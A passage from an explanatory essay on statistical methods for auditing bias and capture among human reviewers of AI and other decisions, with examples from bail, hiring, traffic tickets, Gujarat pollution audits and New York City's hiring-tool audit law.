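release rate for those who would misbehave = share released who misbehaved / μ

This gives 90% and 40% for both groups. Arnold and colleagues average the racial gaps in these two rates, weighting them by how many defendants overall would behave or misbehave.

Court records don't contain μ, because a detained defendant has no chance to miss a court date, but random assignment of judges makes it possible to estimate. New York rotates judges through its courtrooms, so judges who work the same shifts in the same court get a similar mix of defendants. If one of them released everybody, the misconduct rate among that judge's defendants in each group would equal the group's true risk. No judge is that lenient, but some come close. To estimate μ, Arnold and colleagues plotted each judge's release rate against the misconduct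 rate among the people released, and extended the curve to a release rate of 100%.

This put the risk of misconduct at about 35% for white defendants and 44% for Black defendants. Judges released white defendants 6.8 percentage points more often than Black defendants in the same court and period. A gap of 4.2 points, or 62% of the total, remained between white and Black defendants with the same potential for misconduct. The rest reflected the difference in risk. About 87% of the judges contributed to the disparity against Black defendants.

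The extended curve is the weak point because it describes a hypothetical judge. Two other ways of drawing it gave a larger disparity, 5.4 points. If the estimate for white defendants is right, the risk among Black defendants would have to be about 52% for the disparity to vanish, so it is hard to explain the whole disparity by a faulty extrapolation.

Controlling for the wrong variables can also hide part of a disparity. When Arnold and colleagues adjusted for criminal history and type of charge, the disparity fell from 4.2 points to 3.5, because some of it arose through those two variables.

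Prejudice doesn't explain all of the 4.2-point disparity. If police had been quicker to arrest Black people, a judge who gives too much weight to old arrests could treat equally risky people differently without thinking about race. Results from another model in the same paper showed signs of both racial bias and statistical discrimination, in which judges use a group's average risk to judge its members. An outcome test can't detect statistical discrimination when the judges' beliefs about those averages are accurate. The measure of misconduct may also be biased, since it includes new arrests. If police arrest Black defendants more readily for the same behaviour, the true disparity is larger than the estimate.

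Most organisations are too small for this method. A bank with five loan officers can't draw a reliable curve through five points, and perhaps none of them approves nearly everyone. But if the bank already approves a random few of the applicants just below its cut-off, it could measure the risk directly by including some from far below it too, though it would make some very bad loans.

### Changing only the name

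Matched pairs spare the auditor from estimating anyone's risk. Most pairs will get the same answer twice and reveal nothing about bias. The evidence comes from the others. If b pairs win approval only in the group A version and c pairs only in the group B version, then

z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

Suppose a bank's auditor submits 500 pairs. The officers approve both versions of 210 and neither version of 195. They approve only the group A version of 60 and only the group B version of 35. The gap is 25 pairs out of 500, or five percentage points, and z is about 2.6, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

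In the best-known study of this kind, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), Bertrand and Mullainathan answered newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with invented CVs. They randomly gave each CV a name that sounded white or African American. According to Chicago Booth's *Racial Bias in Hiring*, they sent about 5,000 CVs in response to 1,300 advertisements in 2001 and 2002.

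NBER's *Employers' Replies to Racial Names* reports that CVs with white names received 50% more invitations to interview than CVs with African American names. It took about 10 CVs to get one call back with a white name and about 15 with an African American name, which means a third fewer calls per CV for African American names. A better CV also helped white applicants more. Employers who read every application with equal care should have rewarded experience equally, so the difference suggests that some employers read little beyond the name.

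Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, repeated the idea on a much larger scale. They sent more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies, for up to 125 entry-level jobs per company, each in a different county. Every job received four pairs of applications, each pair with one distinctively Black name and one distinctively white name. Employers contacted 24% of the applicants. Black names reduced the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points, or about 9% of the rate for Black applicants.

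Companies varied widely around this average. The worst fifth accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. Kline and colleagues identified 23 companies as discriminating, using a standard that should produce no more than about one false alarm among the 23. An auditor with limited time would do better to visit those companies than to spread the same effort over all 108.

A matched pair gives strong evidence about the decision it tests but only weak evidence about anything beyond it. *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice* (Vecchione, Barocas and Levy, 2021) cites a review of more than 100 matched-pair studies of hiring. Only 13 followed applicants as far as a job offer, and those found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview. Bertrand and Mullainathan checked whether employers were inferring social class from applicants' names, and found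 little evidence of it.

Pairs also miss any bias that works through other facts. If officers unfairly mark down every applicant from a certain district, and most people there belong to group B, a pair with the same address on both versions will show no difference. Arnold and colleagues' method would detect this bias, but it can't show that the name itself changed a decision. Because the two tests measure different things, a clean result on one doesn't cancel a bad result on the other.

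An auditor of human oversight has to choose which AI recommendation to show with each version in a pair. If the auditor runs both versions through the model and the name changes its recommendation, the test will measure the model and the reviewers together. To isolate the reviewers, the auditor should show the same recommendation with both versions. Some pairs should carry a recommendation to approve and others a recommendation to refuse, because a reviewer may treat both groups alike when the model recommends approval but override refusals only for group A.

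### How pooling hides disparities

Kline and colleagues also varied the sex of their applicants. Some companies favoured men and others favoured women, but these preferences cancelled out, so employers contacted men and women equally often on average. An auditor who checked only the average would have reported no discrimination. The gap varied more between companies for sex than for race, with standard deviations of 2.7 and 1.9 percentage points respectively.

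Hiring software can pass an audit for the same reason. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses records from pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants by how they played online games. The records cover about 4.2 million applications for 1,746 positions at 156 employers. Overall, the software recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, so the software passes the four-fifths rule.

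The researchers then tested each position separately. They counted a position as having an adverse impact on a group if its result failed the four-fifths rule and the difference was statistically significant. About 11% of positions had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and 26% of applications from Black people went to those positions. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5% and 15%. If the software had recommended these applicants as often as the most successful group for the same position, about 11,500 more applications from Black people and 29,300 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

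Sarah Bana, one of the researchers, explained the pattern with an example in *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026): a model that selects too many people from one group for warehouse jobs and too few for finance jobs. With invented numbers, and 500 applicants from each group for each job, it might look like this:

| | Group A recommended | Group B recommended | Lower rate as a share of higher | z |
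|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 40% | 55% | 0.73 | −4.7 |
| Finance | 60% | 42% | 0.70 | 5.7 |
| Both together | 50% | 48.5% | 0.97 | 0.7 |

The software's decisions fail the four-fifths rule for each job, in opposite directions, but pass easily when the two jobs are combined. A group B applicant for a finance job gets no benefit from group B's higher selection rate in the warehouse.

Pooling different kinds of decisions can hide a disparity even when the same group does worse in every kind. Suppose a bank's officers approve 70% of group A's applications for small loans and 60% of group B's. For large loans, they approve 40% and 30%. Group B is ten points behind on both. But if small loans, which are easier to get, make up 53% of group B's applications and only 20% of group A's, the overall approval rate is about 46% for each group.

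An auditor who compares only the first and last stages of a process can also miss disparities within it. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of Barcelona's public employment agency, found no significant difference between women's share of the people registered (51.5%) and their share of those hired (49.8%). But it found five disparities within the process. For jobs with mid-range salaries, the shortlisting rate of the disadvantaged sex was only 79% of the other's, and there were pay gaps between men and women in 15 of 20 sectors.

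Bommasani and colleagues argue that auditors should measure adverse impact for each position, as American employment guidelines already do. They note that New York City's guidance on auditing hiring software seems to do the opposite, since its worked example merges data from different positions and employers.

The researchers couldn't tell which applicants would have done the job well, so a disparity in a position is a reason to investigate, not proof of illegal discrimination. They also didn't see how employers used the recommendations. Only about 40% of applicants had stated their race, and the study left out positions with fewer than 30 such applicants, so it probably missed some affected positions.

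Testing hundreds of positions also produces false alarms. Bommasani and colleagues applied a correction that keeps the expected share of false findings to 5%. Without it, they would have found an adverse impact on Black applicants in nearly 18% of positions instead of 11%. A strict correction reduces the number of fair departments that an auditor wrongly accuses, but it also causes the auditor to miss some unfair ones.

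When each role has too few cases to test alone, the auditor can square each role's z and add up the squares, which combines the roles without letting opposite gaps cancel out. In the warehouse and finance example the total is about 55, and with two roles it would exceed 6 by chance only 5% of the time. This shows that the software treats the groups differently in at least one role, but not which one. The auditor should decide how to divide the cases before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough divisions will eventually find a gap.

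## Judging a single reviewer

A bank that finds a gap between two groups can correct a model or a policy without accusing anyone. But calling one loan officer prejudiced may end a career, and there is usually less evidence, because one officer decides far fewer cases than the whole bank. The bank also has many officers to test, so some fair ones will look biased by chance.

### False flags among 200 reviewers

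Suppose a company has 200 reviewers, 10 of whom are biased, and tests each of them for bias at the 5% level with 80% power. It should expect to flag 8 of the biased reviewers and 5% of the 190 fair ones, or 9.5, so more than half of those it flags will be fair.

The share of flagged reviewers who are fair depends partly on how common bias is, so it can exceed the test's 5% level. If 80 of the 200 were biased, the same test would flag 64 biased reviewers and only 6 fair ones.

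The expected share of false flags among all flags is called the false discovery rate. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which starts from each reviewer's p-value, the chance that a fair reviewer would show a gap at least as large. The auditor ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives the one in position k a limit of

k × (target rate) / (number of reviewers)

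With 200 reviewers and a target of 10%, the limits are 0.0005, 0.0010, 0.0015 and so on. The auditor finds the last p-value on the list that is within its limit, and flags that reviewer and everyone ranked above. For example, if the fifth p-value is 0.0021, which is within its limit of 0.0025, and every later one exceeds its limit, the auditor flags the first five reviewers.

This protects fair reviewers, but more of the biased ones escape:

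| Rule | Biased reviewers flagged, out of 10 | Fair reviewers flagged, out of 190 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% test | 8 | 9.5 |
| False discovery rate of about 10% | 4 | 0.5 |
| At most a 5% chance of any false flag | 2 | 0.05 |
| 5% test, then a second 5% test on new cases | 6.4 | 0.5 |

Testing twice works best here, and the company needs new cases from only the 17 or 18 reviewers it flagged the first time. But a second test guards only against flags caused by chance. A reviewer who looked biased because they handle an unusual mix of cases will probably look biased again.

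### How much of a gap is luck

A flag doesn't measure how biased a reviewer is. Suppose a reviewer approves group A 12 percentage points more often than group B, based on about 80 applicants from each group. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is then about 8 points. Across all reviewers, the true gaps average 2 points, with a standard deviation of 4 points. A true gap of 12 points would therefore be very unusual, while an error of 8 points would be ordinary.

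Shrinkage takes this into account by pulling each reviewer's figure towards the average:

best estimate = average + w × (observed gap − average)

w = (true spread)² / [(true spread)² + (standard error)²]

Here w is 16 / (16 + 64) = 0.2, so the best estimate is 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 4 points, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from −3 to 11 points. If the reviewer still showed a 12-point gap after four times as many cases, the standard error would fall to 4 and the estimate would rise to 7.

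The auditor can work out the true spread from the reviewers' results. If their observed gaps have a standard deviation of 8.9 points and the typical standard error is 8, the true spread is about √(8.9² − 8²), or 4 points.

Without shrinkage, a ranking of reviewers tends to put those with the fewest cases at the top and bottom, because chance affects their results most. But the shrinkage formula works best when the true gaps follow a bell curve. If 195 reviewers are fair and five are extremely biased, it will pull the estimates for those five too far towards everyone else's.

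### Speeding tickets in Florida

Goncalves and Mello (2021), in *A Few Bad Apples?*, measured the bias of individual officers in the Florida Highway Patrol. A ticket there for driving 10 miles an hour over the limit costs about $75 more than a ticket for 9. Officers often write 9 as a favour to drivers who were going faster, and Goncalves and Mello examined which drivers got this discount.

Discounted tickets don't show drivers' real speeds, so minority drivers might have received fewer discounts because they drove faster. But about a third of the officers gave almost no discounts, so their tickets showed how fast drivers of each race were going. Mello says in AEA's *More than a few bad apples* (2021) that the researchers used these officers "as a speed gun". For every other officer, they compared how often white and minority drivers were ticketed at 9 miles over the limit, then subtracted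 the difference found among the officers who gave almost no discounts. They also adjusted for the place and time of the stop.

Goncalves and Mello's 2018 draft covers 1.1 million tickets from 1,591 officers. Officers who gave discounts gave them to white drivers at least six percentage points more often than to minority drivers. Across all officers, the median gap was about three points, but a tenth of officers had gaps of 12.8 points or more. Chance explained little of this variation, since the average standard error was 1.4 points and the gaps had a standard deviation of 6.8. With these figures, w is about 0.96, so shrinkage barely changes the estimated gaps.

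The researchers estimated how many officers discriminated by finding the spread of true gaps that would best explain all the noisy estimates together, rather than by counting the statistically significant gaps. The estimated share who discriminated was 42% in the published paper. In the draft it was 41%, with another 7% favouring minority drivers. Auditors can often estimate the number of biased reviewers more reliably than they can identify them.

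An officer who never gives discounts can't show bias in giving them. In the online appendix to the published paper, Goncalves and Mello report that about 70% of the officers who gave discounts discriminated. The share was similar in districts where nearly every officer gave discounts, so they think roughly 70% of all officers would discriminate if they all gave them. Similarly, a reviewer who never overrides an AI system won't override it selectively, but might if a manager told them to use their own judgment.

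The researchers also checked whether a police department could identify biased officers early. In the draft, they flagged 398 officers based on each officer's first 100 tickets. Of these, 32% showed no significant bias over their whole record, and a much stricter threshold only reduced that to 28%. The early test also missed more than half of the officers whose whole record did show significant bias.

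These error rates are only a rough guide. Some of the 32% may have been biased, but too slightly to reach statistical significance. But the whole record included the first 100 tickets, which makes the early test look better than it was. The published appendix avoids this overlap by comparing early tickets only with later ones. An officer at the 80th percentile of early discrimination was at about the 57th percentile later, while one at the 20th was at about the 43rd. Using the first 200 tickets gave nearly the same result, which suggests that officers' behaviour had really changed. Goncalves and Mello would use the early figures to choose whom to train, but they warn against using them to discipline or remove anyone.

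Complaints would not have helped the department find these officers. Mello says that officers with more complaints or use-of-force incidents did not appear more biased, and that the strongest predictor of bias was the officer's race, with non-white officers discriminating less. In the researchers' simulations, firing the most biased officers barely narrowed the overall gap, because those officers also often gave discounts, including to minority drivers.

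Few auditors will have anything as useful as the Florida officers who gave no discounts. A 2009 study by Ridgeway and MacDonald compared New York police officers with colleagues working nearby. This method can find someone who is more biased than their colleagues but, unlike matched pairs, it can't detect a bias they all share.

### Telling inability from prejudice

A loan officer who misses more faults in one group's files may be favouring that group or may not know how to read its documents. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose using signal detection theory, a method from psychology, to separate such explanations. The theory distinguishes a reviewer's sensitivity, which is how well they tell faulty outputs from sound ones, from their criterion, which is how much evidence they demand before objecting.

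The auditor needs two rates, which seeded cases can supply. H is the share of faulty outputs the reviewer objects to, and F is the share of sound outputs the reviewer objects to. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, give the standard formulas:

sensitivity: d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion: c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a rate into a position on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher d′ means better detection, and a higher c means the reviewer requires stronger evidence.

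Suppose a loan officer checks applications that a model has recommended for approval, some of them wrongly. The top row shows the officer's results for group A, and the others show two possible results for group B:

| | Faults caught | Sound outputs rejected | Sensitivity, d′ | Criterion, c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80% | 10% | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Group B, stricter criterion | 67% | 4% | 2.19 | 0.66 |
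| Group B, lower sensitivity | 60% | 10% | 1.53 | 0.51 |

An officer who catches 67% of the faults in group B's files, with 4% false alarms, can spot faults there about as well as in group A's files, but wants more proof before objecting. The officer gives only group B the benefit of the doubt, which is what prejudice would look like.

An officer who catches 60% of group B's faulty applications, with 10% false alarms, is less able to tell them from sound ones. The value of c also rises, even though the officer rejects sound applications as often as before. It rises only because the formula measures c from the midpoint between faulty and sound applications, and that midpoint moves when the two become harder to tell apart.

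Low sensitivity for one group doesn't rule out bias, because the officer may be skimming that group's files. Gaube and colleagues list poor attention, motivation and training among the reasons reviewers miss warning signs. The auditor can check how long the officer spent on each group's files, or retest the officer with plenty of time. If the officer catches the faults in the retest, a lack of knowledge didn't cause the earlier misses.

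If sensitivity is low for every group, the task may be too hard, as it may have been for the doctors in the heart-sound experiment by Schlicker and colleagues. Giving the same seeded cases to several other reviewers would show whether the reviewer is unusually weak.

A shift in the criterion can also have innocent causes, such as the design of the screen. Benk and Miller asked 290 people to judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme. Some worked alone, and others had help from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Those who saw its recommendations needed less evidence to say the theme was present, with c lower by 0.19 to 0.34, but their accuracy and sensitivity were not significantly different. People who knew more about this kind of task had better sensitivity but did not have a different criterion. An auditor should therefore compare reviewers who use the same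 screen, and check whether it shows both groups' cases in the same way.

The reviewer may also have a good reason to apply different criteria to the two groups. According to *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), the best criterion depends on how common errors are and how harmful misses and false alarms are. If the model is wrong about 10% of group A's applications and 5% of group B's, a reviewer who wanted only to minimise harm would demand about twice as much evidence before objecting in group B. The law may still forbid treating the groups differently, but the auditor should check the model's error rates before calling the reviewer prejudiced.

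These formulas work poorly with small samples. If a reviewer catches all 10 seeded faults, z is infinite. The same paper therefore recommends adding half a case to the number caught and one to the total, which gives 10.5 out of 11, or 95%. To detect a fall in d′ from 2.12 to 1.53 with 80% power, an auditor would need roughly 215 faulty and 215 sound cases for each group. Few organisations could hide that many test cases in one person's work in a year.

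Every seeded case also needs a right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier note that the unbiased outcome is difficult or even impossible to identify for many oversight decisions. Langer and colleagues point out that testing whether reviewers notice unfair outputs requires choosing a standard of fairness. That choice can determine whether a reviewer passes the test.

### Does the reviewer know something the model doesn't?

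A reviewer can be less accurate than a model and still know useful things that the model doesn't. A doctor who talks to a patient may learn about a medicine that the medical record leaves out. Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, designed a test for such knowledge:

1. Find pairs of cases whose recorded facts are identical or nearly so.
2. Count how many of the reviewers' decisions turned out to be wrong.
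3. Toss a coin for each pair, and swap the two decisions if it lands heads.
4. Count the wrong decisions again, and repeat the coin tosses many times, for example 1,000.
5. Work out how often the shuffled decisions were at least as good as the real ones.

If reviewers use only the recorded facts, swapping their decisions between cases with identical recorded facts shouldn't matter. If such swaps nearly always make the decisions worse, the reviewers must have known something else that was relevant.

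The researchers applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Doctors had to decide whom to admit to hospital, and their decisions were right only 55% of the time, mostly because they admitted many people who could have gone home. A standard risk score used nine facts about each patient. Admitting everyone who scored above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed care, compared with the doctors' 99%.

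Yet the doctors passed the test easily. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical facts, swapping the two patients' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed errors in only two. In the other 956, a swap would not have changed the number of errors, because both patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome.

So few pairs are informative that the test is hard to use on one person. When the researchers used only 100 pairs, six were informative, and the result was not significant even though five of the six favoured the doctors. The study tested the doctors as a group, so it doesn't show which of them had the extra knowledge.

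The test also assumes that decisions don't affect outcomes, but admitting a patient may prevent the harm the doctor feared. A bank would also lack outcomes for the applicants it rejected. Passing doesn't prove fairness, because a loan officer could pass by discriminating if the recorded facts leave out ethnicity and ethnicity happens to predict repayment.

Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) point out in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that extra knowledge doesn't necessarily improve decisions either. Suppose a bank approves anyone with less than a 20% chance of default, and its model puts an applicant's chance at 5%. A loan officer knows something that could change that estimate to 2% or 12%. This improves the prediction, but the bank approves the loan in both cases.

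Shah and colleagues tested this with a chest X-ray model and five radiologists. For the cases where a radiologist and the model disagreed most, they estimated how often the radiologist's opinion would leave the best decision unchanged. The estimate was 11% when the rule was to treat a patient if disease was more likely than not, and 97% when the rule required a probability of five in six. The radiologists knew just as much under both rules, so whether a review is worth doing depends partly on where the organisation sets its threshold.

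### Signs that suggest capture

A captured reviewer may be skilled and treat every ethnic group alike, so the tests above can miss them. Decisions made for bribes, like the account reinstatements at Amazon, may leave other patterns.

One sign of capture is that a reviewer's favours go disproportionately to one beneficiary. Suppose a loan officer waives the usual proof of income 40 times in a year, and 12 of the waivers go to clients of one mortgage broker, who brings in 5% of the applications. If waivers were unrelated to brokers, that broker's clients would get about two of them, and the chance of 12 or more would be less than one in a million. An auditor who checked 200 officers against 100 brokers, which makes 20,000 combinations, would still rarely see such a result by chance.

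Another sign is an unusual pattern in which cases reach a reviewer. If 20 officers receive applications at random, each should get one or two of a broker's 30 applications. The chance that a particular officer gets nine or more is about one in 100,000, so someone has probably interfered with the random assignment.

A reviewer's behaviour may also change suddenly. A cumulative-sum chart detects this by adding up small excesses that would look unremarkable in any single week. Suppose an officer normally grants 5 waivers a week, and the auditor wants to know if the number rises to 10. The auditor sets an allowance halfway between, at 7.5, and updates a running total each week:

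new total = old total + this week's waivers − 7.5, or zero if the result is negative

In a normal week, 5 − 7.5 is negative, so the total stays at zero. The auditor investigates when the total reaches 10. If the officer starts granting 10 waivers a week, that takes four weeks:

| Week after the change | Waivers | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 5 |
| 3 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 (alarm) |

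The last week in which the total was zero also roughly dates the change, and the auditor can compare that date with events such as the arrival of a new manager or client.

If honest waivers come at random at 5 a week, one officer will cause a false alarm less than once in 39 years on average, and 200 officers will cause at most about five a year. Real workloads vary more than that, so false alarms will be more common. The chart is also poor at catching modest corruption. An officer who sells two waivers a week on top of five honest ones averages seven, which is below the allowance, and may escape notice for years. A lower allowance would catch this officer sooner but cause more false alarms.

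All three patterns can have innocent causes:

| Sign | Innocent causes | Useful check |
|---|---|---|
| One broker's clients get many of the waivers | The broker serves self-employed people or prepares unusually good files | A blind second review of that broker's cases, mixed with others |
| Waivers rise suddenly | A new policy, a seasonal rush or a colleague's absence | Whether other officers' waivers rose too, and whether the share of cases with waivers rose or only the number |
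| One officer gets too many of a broker's cases | Language skills, shift patterns, or a rule that returning applicants see the same officer | The log of who assigned each case and why |

The signs are more convincing when they coincide. If in March waivers rose, the extra ones went to one broker's clients, and those clients' applications began to bypass the lottery, few innocent explanations would fit. One is that the bank may have made this officer the broker's regular contact then, and the broker's clients may often lack the usual paperwork. The auditor should check the staffing records before accusing anyone of taking bribes.

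## Choosing an external auditor

A bank's own staff could run most of the tests for bias and capture. They know the work, and they can check decisions every week instead of once a year. But they answer to the same managers as the loan officers, so a checker who finds that the head of lending has been discouraging overrides may have to report it to the head of lending.

An outsider can criticise managers at less personal risk than an employee can. Outsiders are more likely to question rules that insiders have got used to, such as a guideline that leaves out a whole category of harm. Rejected applicants also have more reason to believe an outsider.

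These advantages depend on whether the organisation hires the outsider. Cen and Alur call auditors it hires "external" and use "third-party" for those who work independently of it, such as regulators and journalists. A hired auditor belongs to a separate firm but still depends on the client for income.

A client that hires an external auditor still needs internal checks. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) draw on experience at the auditing firm BABL AI in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, which describes two ways to divide the work. Either the auditor runs the tests, or the client runs them and the auditor checks the evidence. They base their own method on the second, partly because auditors may be poor judges of tests they ran themselves, but accept that the first may protect better against rubber-stamping. An auditor of human oversight should run at least the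 seeded cases, since a client that places its own test cases can warn the reviewers.

### How clients capture their auditors

An auditor who hopes to be hired again has a reason to judge the client leniently, even if nobody offers a bribe. Lam and colleagues therefore count auditors as independent only if they have no contract with the client, or if strict safeguards prevent a conflict of interest when the client pays. These safeguards could include banning auditors from selling the client other services, making them legally liable for false assurance, and letting the government choose the auditor.

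Clients can also shop for a favorable opinion. Suppose a bank's oversight is faulty, and each auditor independently has a 30% chance of missing the fault. If the bank quietly hires five auditors and publishes only the best report, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of getting a clean one, even if every auditor is honest. The bank couldn't do this if it had to announce each audit in advance.

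Even if a client can't choose its auditor, it may still control what the auditor sees. A bank might hand over 500 genuine files, all from its best-run branches. Cen and Alur argue that auditors of an AI system must at least be able to submit any input and observe the output. The equivalent for human reviewers is choosing which seeded cases to send them and which past files to open. These tests can't reveal anyone's intentions, so an auditor looking for capture also needs managers' instructions and the log of who assigned each case.

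### Pollution audits in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator.

An auditor could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off anyone who filed a false report. Even so, many auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but a proper one cost around 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind.

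Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement. They took all 473 plants that had to have this kind of audit in two industrial regions and randomly put about half of them under new rules for two years:

- A lottery gave each plant an auditor, and the plant had to accept the result.
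- A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, about $900, for each plant.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers call these visits back-checks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely the auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

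The other plants went on hiring and paying their own auditors. Near the end of the second year, the colleges also repeated readings at some of these plants, without telling the auditors beforehand. The published estimates imply roughly these results:

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
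| Excess in the auditors' figures | 29 points | 5 points |

The new rules therefore removed about four-fifths of the false reports. Under the old rules, the deception was clear from the auditors' figures for soot and dust from boiler chimneys. Auditors reported 73% of plants just below the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, while the back-checks found only 19% in that range and 59% over the limit.

Some firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new rules. Replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones therefore doesn't explain the improvement.

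Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, they can't say how much each contributed. There is some evidence that paying by accuracy helped, since auditors under the new rules reported much more pollution once it began. Higher pay alone would probably have done little, because an auditor whom nobody checks can take the extra money and still lie. Back-checks make repeated lying risky even when they cover few readings. If each reading has a 20% chance of being checked, an auditor who invents ten has about an 89% chance of having at least one checked.

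Plants also reduced their pollution under the new rules. About six months after the last audit visits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of plants under the old rules. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the difference. When the researchers limited the influence of the most extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14.

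The share of readings within the legal limit did not rise significantly in that final survey, because the dirtiest plants made nearly all the reductions and many were still over the limit afterwards. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants, or cut off their power, in more than 70% of cases where pollution exceeded ten times the limit, but in less than 10% of cases where it was under one and a half times the limit. Honest reports therefore gave the dirtiest plants the most reason to cut pollution.

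The researchers tentatively estimate the cost at $1,300 per plant and the benefit at $7,300, but warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. They also measured only two years, and back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

### What carries over to AI

AI auditors often face the same conflict of interest, because the company they audit chooses and pays them. Duflo and colleagues think this conflict exists wherever private auditors check compliance. In every market for these audits that they knew of in 2013, the audited party hired the auditor directly.

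Back-checks should work well for the parts of an audit that someone can repeat. A second team can recalculate approval rates from the same records, which, unlike a factory's smoke, don't change between visits. Seeded cases are harder to repeat, because reviewers may remember them or have improved since the first test. Judgments, such as whether a manager's instruction was improper, are the hardest to back-check. Two honest auditors might disagree, so paying them for agreement could encourage each to guess what the other will say.

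A lottery also needs enough qualified auditors. Gujarat had 42 firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified by the regulator. Lam and colleagues note that AI auditing has no official certification bodies or agreed standards. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for more than a year at a time where they need a long time to understand a client's work.

The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce, because Gujarat's regulator could cut off a plant's electricity. An accurate report on a bank's reviewers may change little if nobody has to act on it.

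A single bank can't create a central fund, but it can copy parts of the arrangement. Its board could appoint the auditor, so that the head of lending has no say. Several banks could pay into a common fund and let their trade association assign auditors by lot, as long as the association doesn't see its job as protecting members from bad news.

### New York City's audits of hiring tools

New York City was the first place to require bias audits of commercial hiring software. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021*, enforced since July 2023, calls for an "impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". Employers must have each covered tool audited every year and publish a summary of the audit.

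The audit compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and races, or scores them above the median. It divides each group's rate by the highest group rate to get an "impact ratio". If a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the women's ratio is 0.8.

New York City's AI bias audit law doesn't cover the people who use the tools. *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), a presentation by DCWP, the city agency that enforces the law, explains that a tool is covered only if it is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human choice. According to Fisher Phillips' *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes NYC's AI Bias Audit Law*, employers whose managers play the predominant role can properly say that the law doesn't apply to them. An employer is therefore less likely to need an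 audit the more power it gives its reviewers.

Even when a tool is covered, the audit measures only the tool's output. Suppose a tool recommends half the applicants in each group. If recruiters then override it as selectively as the loan officer in the earlier example, so that 58% of group A and 49% of group B get an interview, the audit would still report a perfect ratio of 1.0.

The law doesn't solve the problem of who hires the auditor either. Under New York City's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the employer still hires the auditor, although the rules exclude anyone who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, anyone employed by the employer or vendor, and anyone with a significant financial interest in either.

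Researchers have had trouble even finding the audits. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours searching and had found 44 reports covering 116 audits by early November 2024. Only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one. The city kept no public register, and some employers replaced the previous year's report with the new one at the same web address. One report disappeared before the team could verify its data.

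An employer without an audit isn't necessarily breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their tools are covered. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) is named after this problem. Wright and colleagues prefer the term "disparate impact audit" to the law's "bias audit" because the audits measure only one kind of bias, and only by race and gender.

Missing data can make the published ratios look better than they should. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 people in group A and 45 of 100 in group B, a ratio of 0.9. If another 40 applicants from group B left the question about race blank, and the tool selected only five of them, the true ratio would be about 0.71. After accounting for applicants like these, Gerchick and colleagues found that many tools could be failing the four-fifths rule.

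In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public agencies, reported that the city's enforcement of the law was "ineffective". The city agency had reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The examination was in effect a back-check on the city's reviewers, who had neither followed their formal procedure nor consulted the city's technology office. Some of the potential violations concerned the auditors' independence, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

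The city mostly waited for complaints, but when the comptroller's staff made test calls to its phone line about hiring tools, 75% never reached the right agency. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer. Rejected applicants rarely know how a tool treated other people, so a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers obey the law.

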